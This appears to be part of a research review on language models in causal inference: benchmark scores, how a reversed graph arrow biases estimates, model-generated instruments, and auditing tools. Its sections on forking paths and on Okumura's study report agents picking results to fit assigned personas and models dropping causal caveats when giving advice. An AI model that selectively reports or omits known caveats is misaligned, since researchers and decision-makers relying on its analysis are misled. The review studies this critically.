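GPT-6 Astra passed in 43% of the systems, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. All three are 2026 models. The open models and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed in fewer than 4%. The share of systems that the three leading models repaired, whether or not they could explain the cause, depended heavily on the kind of problem:

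| Problem | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one control can reach the hidden cause | 83% | 61% | 65% |
| A control improves the reported result but not the real one | 78% | 72% | 72% |
| Confounding makes a helpful change look harmful | 56% | 39% | 38% |
| Two controls work mainly in combination | 61% | 50% | 3% |
| Two separate causes | 6% | 0% | 2% |
| A treatment helps one subgroup and harms another | 6% | 0% | 0% |

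The GPT-6 models tested the right control in the right direction in about 90% of the systems, but they tried a repair that worked in only about half of their investigations. In the rest, they usually lacked the right dose or a second control. Once a model had tried a working repair, it recommended that repair 95% of the time, so the main difficulty was finding one.

A simple program did almost as well as the best model at this search. It ranks the controls by their correlation with the outcome and then tests them in experiments. It repaired 51% of the systems, compared with 53% for GPT-6 Astra, but could not explain the causes well. It had an advantage because it kept all its data in memory, whereas the models were given only their latest result and their own notes, unless they used code to look up earlier data. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the full history, its pass rate rose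 from 41% in a first run to 56%.

In a second task, the question states the causal comparison or decision, and the model has four turns to collect evidence and answer. The models ranked very differently than in the first task. Claude Opus 5.5 scored between 83% and 94%, depending on how the researchers set up the agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro between 79% and 90%, and GPT-6 Astra between 41% and 77%. GPT-4o scored between 33% and 44%, no better than the roughly 40% it got by guessing without data.

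## How a model's causal errors reach a researcher's estimate

A language model can contribute to every stage of an applied study, from choosing which variables to measure to writing the conclusion. Some of its mistakes conflict with the data, so a routine test can catch them, but others change the estimate without leaving any sign in the data.

### One reversed arrow

Suppose a training course raises workers' skill by 0.5 units, and each unit of skill raises wages by 0.4 units. Training also raises wages directly by 0.1, perhaps because employers value the certificate. The total effect of training is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.3. All the relationships are linear, each variable has a standard deviation of 1, and no outside factor affects more than one of the variables. A simple regression of wages on training therefore estimates the total effect correctly.

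A researcher asks a model how the three variables are connected, and the model draws the arrow from skill to training instead of the reverse. The mistake is understandable, because employers often send their most able workers on courses. Skill now looks like a confounder, so the researcher controls for it. This removes the part of training's effect that passes through skill, and the estimate falls to 0.1, a third of the true effect.

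No test on these three variables can detect the error, because both graphs connect every pair. A larger sample only makes the wrong estimate look more certain. With 10,000 workers, the 95% interval would run from about 0.08 to 0.12.

The harm depends on which arrow is wrong, as a comparison with other mistakes in the same graph shows:

| Mistake | F1 score of the graph | Role of skill in the graph | Estimated effect of training | Can the data contradict the graph? |
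|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | Mediator | 0.3 | – |
| Training–skill arrow reversed | 0.67 | Confounder | 0.1 | No |
| Skill–wages arrow reversed | 0.67 | Common effect | 0.3 | No |
| Direct arrow from training to wages missing | 0.80 | Mediator | 0.3 | Yes, in a large sample |
| Arrow from training to skill missing | 0.80 | Separate cause of wages | 0.3, or 0.1 with skill as a control | Yes, easily |

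The two graphs with a reversed arrow have the same F1 score, so a benchmark that scores only the graph can't distinguish them, even though one leads to the correct estimate and the other to an estimate one third that size.

*Selecting valid adjustment sets with uncertain causal graphs* (2025) warns that if an algorithm produced the graph, standard rules for choosing controls can fail in this way without the user realising. Automatic selection of controls can cause the same problem without a language model. In one experiment in *Doubly robust identification of treatment effects from multiple environments* (2025), a statistical method usually controlled for the mediator and so missed part of the effect.

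In a larger graph, one mistake can cause others. *CauTion* describes a hybrid method that has a model orient one line at a time and then works out which other directions must follow. Suppose the true graph is D → C → B → A, and the algorithm has found the lines but not their directions. If the model wrongly chooses A → B, all three arrows end up reversed, because the method must then choose B → C and C → D to avoid creating a collider that the data rule out.

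### Variables that nobody measured

Researchers also use a causal graph to decide what to measure. *Mitigating Omitted Variable Bias in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) treats deciding which variables to measure and which to control for as the same question, so a variable left out at this stage is also missing from the analysis.

Suppose motivation has a correlation of 0.5 with training and raises wages by 0.2 per unit. If the model doesn't list motivation as a variable and the researcher doesn't think to measure it, a regression of wages on training gives 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4, when the true effect of training is 0.3. The researcher can't detect the error from the dataset because it has no column for motivation.

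Models may be useful here because they can quickly list possible confounders. *Mining Causality* (Han, 2024) describes two prompts for this. The first has GPT-4 play the person making a decision and list what would influence it. The second asks which of those factors also directly affect the outcome. For a study of minimum wages and pay in fast-food restaurants, GPT-4 suggested controls such as inflation, union membership and the share of people in gig work.

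The prompts are meant to exclude mediators, but GPT-4's list also included staff turnover, which a higher minimum wage could reduce. The variable's name doesn't indicate whether turnover was measured before the increase, when it might be a reasonable control, or afterwards, when it could be a mediator, like skill in the training example.

### Asking a model for instruments

If nobody measured motivation, the researcher might look for an instrument. Han's main proposal is a way to get new ones from a model in two steps:

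1. The prompt tells the model to play a person making a decision, such as a high-school graduate considering college. It asks for 40 measurable factors that would influence the decision but would affect the outcome, such as later earnings, only through it.
2. A second prompt describes the person in more detail and asks which of the 40 factors have no association with likely confounders, such as ability, personality and school quality.

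Neither prompt mentions instruments. When Han asked for them directly, GPT-4 mostly repeated well-known ones from the economics literature.

Han tried the method in three areas of economics, with two examples in each:

- **Returns to schooling.** For college attendance, GPT-4 suggested distance from home, which economists already use, and apparently new candidates such as campus crime and housing capacity.
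- **Demand and supply.** Playing a dealer who sets prices at a fish market, it suggested the weather, fuel costs and import tariffs. The other example concerned how much labour and capital a manufacturer uses.
- **Peer effects.** Playing a teenager in urban Indonesia whose smoking might influence friends, it suggested access to smartphones and how often the teenager posts on social media. The other example concerned farmers adopting new technology.

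Nine economists rated all 70 candidates from 1 to 5 for validity, and also rated how likely each was to appear in earlier research. The average validity of the most established instruments ranged from 2.0 to 3.7 across the six examples. Han counts 21 new candidates that scored at least as high as the established ones in the same example. Ten of the 21 were for teenage smoking, where the established instruments scored lowest. The count is also generous, because each candidate's score came only from the economists who considered it new, who may have been few.

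Han then used five versions of the prompts to generate 6,000 candidates with GPT-4o, and had GPT-5 score them, with its scores adjusted to match the economists'. With the two-step role-play, 34% of the candidates counted as new, versus 7% with a single direct request. Their average validity was slightly lower, at 2.54 versus 2.77. Three quarters of the role-play runs produced at least one new candidate that GPT-5 rated 3 or higher for validity, compared with 27–42% of the direct-request runs.

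The role-play prompts therefore seem to be a good way to get unfamiliar ideas. The scores do not show that any of the instruments is valid, because GPT-5 was predicting the opinions of economists, who could not observe validity either.

Han also used GPT-4 to look for cutoffs that could support a regression discontinuity design. In four of five well-known studies, it found the running variable (the measure the cutoff applies to) that the original researchers had used. It also suggested new running variables, but some belonged to different policies. For an Italian job-training programme, one suggestion was the minimum salary for an EU work permit. Han checked the cutoffs against official sources and had to correct or update some.

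### Why a plausible argument does not make an instrument valid

Researchers can use data to confirm that an instrument changes who gets the treatment, but they usually have to argue that it has no other connection to the outcome. A model can produce a convincing argument for that claim even when the claim is false.

In the college example, the second prompt ruled out anything associated with school quality. GPT-4's final list still included library size, the quality of campus facilities and the use of technology in classrooms, all arguably measures of school quality. Its justification for library size was that the college's funding and priorities determine it. That may be true, but well-funded colleges may also teach better. The economists who considered classroom technology new gave it a higher average score than the established instruments.

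Weather is a more credible instrument for the price of fish, since storms make fishing harder. Han used a second model to generate objections to each candidate, and the objection to weather was that it can also keep customers away from the market. GPT-4 then replaced local weather with global climate patterns such as El Niño. This answers the objection, but global patterns have much less influence on the price of fish on a given day.

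The training example shows why that matters. Ordinary regression gives 0.4 because of motivation, while the true effect is 0.3. Suppose that living near the training centre increases training and has a small direct effect on wages, because the centre is close to better jobs. The instrument then gives

0.3 + (direct effect on wages) / (effect on training)

If the two effects are 0.05 and 0.5, the estimate is 0.4, no better than ordinary regression. If living nearby increases training by only 0.1, the estimate is 0.8. *Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference* (2025) derives a general formula that also implies that a weak instrument magnifies even slight violations of the assumptions.

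A second instrument allows a partial test, since two valid instruments should give similar estimates if the effect is the same for everyone. But travel time to the centre would probably have the same flaw as distance, so both could give an estimate of 0.4. *Estimating Causal Effects with Observational Data* (2025), a guide for applied economists, describes such tests as basically uninformative unless there are good theoretical reasons to trust enough of the instruments.

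*IV Co-Scientist* (Sheth, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models avoid instruments that researchers have discredited. One was rainfall, which economists had used to study how economic conditions affect civil conflict, although rainfall may affect conflict in other ways. GPT-4o proposed the discredited instrument in four of five cases, and o3-mini did so in all five. The paper reports that a second model often rejected these proposals, but its table labels the results ambiguously, so the success rate is unclear.

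They also built a system that searches a database of more than 500 country statistics for instruments. For five cause-and-effect pairs, they checked whether two proposed instruments gave more similar estimates than two randomly chosen variables. The proposed instruments' estimates were more similar, but the difference was statistically significant at the 5% level for only two pairs. Agreeing more closely than random variables is also a low standard, and instruments that share a flaw would meet it.

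The system's instruments were fairly weak as well. Their F-statistics, which measure strength, were between 10 and 20 in the main results. Sheth and colleagues use the traditional minimum of 10. The guide for applied economists cites newer research that found ordinary regression was often closer to the truth when the F-statistic was below 20, and that recommends a minimum of 50 for a single instrument.

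A long list of candidate instruments also lets a researcher try them all and report the one with the best statistics. Keane, Neal and Vu (2026) show in *Instrument-Hacking* that this biases the typical estimate towards the ordinary regression result. In the training example, it would pull the estimate from 0.3 towards 0.4, restoring some of the bias that the instrument was supposed to remove. In simulations based on published studies, the bias was substantial with only a few instruments and grew as more became available. Stevenson and Fischman (2026) argue in *Humans in the Loop* that researchers' choices can cause a large bias even when the F-statistic is 200.

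Rejecting a valid instrument can also widen the range of possible effects. *Uncertainty-aware Causal Decision Making via Effect Bound Decomposition* (2026) gives an example with two valid instruments, which place the effect between 0.01 and 0.41. If the graph wrongly includes an arrow from one of them to the outcome, the range widens to −0.23 to 0.59. If it includes wrong arrows from both, the range is −0.35 to 0.67. The wider ranges still contain the correct one, but the researcher can no longer tell that the effect is positive.

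### Different estimates from the same data

The estimate depends on many smaller decisions even when the question and the data are fixed. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), AI agents were told to estimate the same quantity from the same data to test the same hypothesis, but reached sharply different conclusions. They used different numbers of control variables, types of regression and methods for calculating standard errors, and only some combined time periods. The choice of model and the persona in the prompt also affected how often an agent concluded that the data supported the hypothesis.

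*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) examines how personas have this effect. Agents with opposing beliefs tried different analyses and then selected results that fitted their persona. Among analyses that passed a review for major errors, some found a positive effect and others a negative one. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), in similar research by Bertran and colleagues, 86% of the reports passed an independent AI review, but the choice of model and persona could still influence the conclusions of methodologically sound runs.

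A review of this kind could easily miss the reversed arrow. One agent might control for skill and report 0.1, while another leaves it out and reports 0.3. Both analyses could have correct code, suitable standard errors and a clear explanation. A researcher who writes "we hope to show that the course pays off" might also make an agent more likely to report 0.3.

### Losing caution in the written conclusion

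A correct estimate can still lead to a misleading conclusion. Locher, Stensrud and Sarvet (2025), in *Interpretational errors with instrumental variables*, reviewed 309 instrumental-variable studies from leading journals in economics, political science, epidemiology and medicine. Such studies often estimate the effect only for people whose treatment depends on the instrument. The review found that researchers often undermine their conclusions by writing as if they had estimated the effect that originally interested them. A model that learns from such papers, or summarises them, may repeat the mistake. The EconCausal tests showed that models also tend to rely too heavily on results from other settings.

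Hiroshi Okumura's June 2026 study *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* tested whether models keep warning about weak causal evidence when someone asks for practical advice. In one of its six scenarios about companies adopting generative AI, adopting firms had labour costs 15% lower on average, but firms of a certain size or in certain industries may be more likely to adopt AI.

Each model received the same facts in two ways. The academic prompt asked for a logical examination "from the perspective of causal relationships". The advisory prompt asked what management should do, in a form suitable for a meeting. With ten runs of each, the four models gave 480 answers. An answer counted as cautious if it named a specific problem, such as a confounder or reverse causation:

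| Model | Cautious, academic prompt | Cautious, advisory prompt | Incautious advisory answers that became cautious after a follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 16.7% | 91.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18.3% | 98.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 16.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7% | 6.7% | 71.4% |

In the follow-up, tested in a separate set of runs, Okumura asked the model to reconsider its judgement from the perspective of causal relationships, without mentioning confounders or any other specific problem. The models could evidently identify the problems but usually didn't when asked for advice.

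How often the advisory answers were cautious depended heavily on the exact request. Of the 35 cautious answers, 34 came from a scenario in which the user asked how to judge whether to adopt AI. In the other five scenarios, users asked for a plan or a persuasive explanation, and only one of 200 answers was cautious. Okumura identified this pattern after seeing the results, and only one scenario had the more open question.

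The comparison probably overstates the effect of asking for advice, because the academic prompt asked the models to think about causation and the advisory prompt did not. A better test would add the same instruction to the advisory prompt. Okumura also limited most answers to 1,000 tokens, which may have cut off warnings at the end of some answers. All the prompts were in Japanese, and Claude Opus 4.7 graded every answer, including its own. Okumura checked 50 of Opus 4.7's advisory answers and agreed with 90% of the grades. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released stronger models since.

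### Auditing the assumptions

Models can also review a study's assumptions. *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, September 2026) presents ARGUS, a system for reviewing difference-in-differences studies, which researchers often use to evaluate carbon prices and emission standards. ARGUS checks 11 aspects of a study, including parallel trends, other policies that started at the same time, and whether people reacted before the policy began.

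For each aspect, a program searches the paper for relevant passages. GPT-4o then rates the risk as low, medium or high, or as "unknown" if it classifies none of the passages as relevant. The ratings describe the evidence in the paper and do not establish whether the assumption is true.

Zhang and colleagues first wrote a short artificial study with good evidence on all 11 aspects, then planted one flaw at a time. ARGUS detected eight of the 11 flaws (73%), while a keyword-search program detected two (18%). However, when GPT-4o received the whole study, it detected nine flaws with all 11 questions in one prompt and all 11 flaws with each question asked separately. ARGUS's search step therefore made detection worse on these short texts.

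In a larger test with 33 flaws, ARGUS caught 89% of those the researchers wrote into the text but only 45% of those they created by deleting evidence. In most of the missed deletions, it found no relevant passage and answered "unknown". When Zhang and colleagues ran the system with Claude Opus 4.8, it caught all 22 written flaws. However, it also flagged the version without the flaw in 18 of the 22 comparisons, so its objections would not be much help to a researcher.

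Real papers were harder. ARGUS returned "unknown" for about 40% of its assessments of 26 economics papers. On five of these papers, two people independently rated all 11 aspects and then settled their differences. ARGUS rated 33 of the 55 items. Of those ratings, 25 were too severe, eight were correct and none were too lenient. For 19 of the 22 items ARGUS left unrated, both people had found relevant evidence in the paper.

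ARGUS's ratings were severe mainly because it often treated a failed search as missing evidence. A simple correction raised the number of matching ratings from eight to 25, but Zhang and colleagues had developed it on the same five papers, and answering "medium" every time would have matched 26. They designed ARGUS for climate policy, but none of the real papers evaluated a climate policy, so its performance on such papers is unknown.

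### Checks for researchers

The best-supported check is to compare the model's answers with a simple baseline. The constant "medium" rating is one such baseline. Another is always answering "difference-in-differences", which matched the published method more often than GPT-5.1 did on recent policy studies. For control variables, a useful baseline is to adjust only for variables recorded before the treatment. If the workers in the example took their skill test after the course, this rule would leave skill out and give the correct estimate of 0.3. The rule is not always right, but a researcher should have a reason for departing from it.

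Testing a model on relationships published after its training ended gives a better idea of how it will do on a new question. Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse on the newer pairs of economic studies. A drop like this can mean that the earlier score was inflated, although the newer material may also be harder. The test doesn't show whether a particular arrow in a causal graph is correct.

Replacing variable names with neutral labels has also exposed the shortcuts of models fine-tuned on Corr2Cause, and swapping a drink's name showed that GPT-4o was ignoring the data. The check works when the data contain the answer. In the training example, the data don't determine the direction of the arrow, so a model that saw only "X1" and "X2" would have to guess.

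Repeating a question with different wording can identify unstable answers, such as Llama-3.3-70B's causal graphs, which changed greatly with the format of the question. Agreement among the answers is much weaker evidence about their accuracy, because a model can repeat the same mistake every time, as in the forecasts of field experiments. When an agent does the analysis, it would be sensible to include prompts that suggest opposite expectations. For written advice, asking Okumura's follow-up question takes little effort and made 186 of 207 incautious answers cautious, though nobody tested whether readers then made better decisions.

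Reporting results under rival graphs is sensible, but these studies have not tested whether it improves researchers' conclusions. *Your Assumed DAG is Wrong and Here's How To Deal With It* (2025) argues that an estimate based on a single assumed graph is likely to be as faulty as the graph. In the training example, the researcher would report an effect of 0.3 if training affects skill and 0.1 if skill affects training. This becomes impractical if many arrows are uncertain, since ten uncertain arrows allow up to 1,024 graphs. Researchers can reduce the number of graphs by considering only the arrows that would change the choice of controls or instruments.

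Making a named person answerable for each assumption is also sensible but unproven. People can miss errors too, and the volunteers who rated GPT-4's graphs sometimes preferred them to the experts'. But a person can get information that is in neither the dataset nor the model's training text. In the job-training example, someone could ask the employer when the workers took the skill test.
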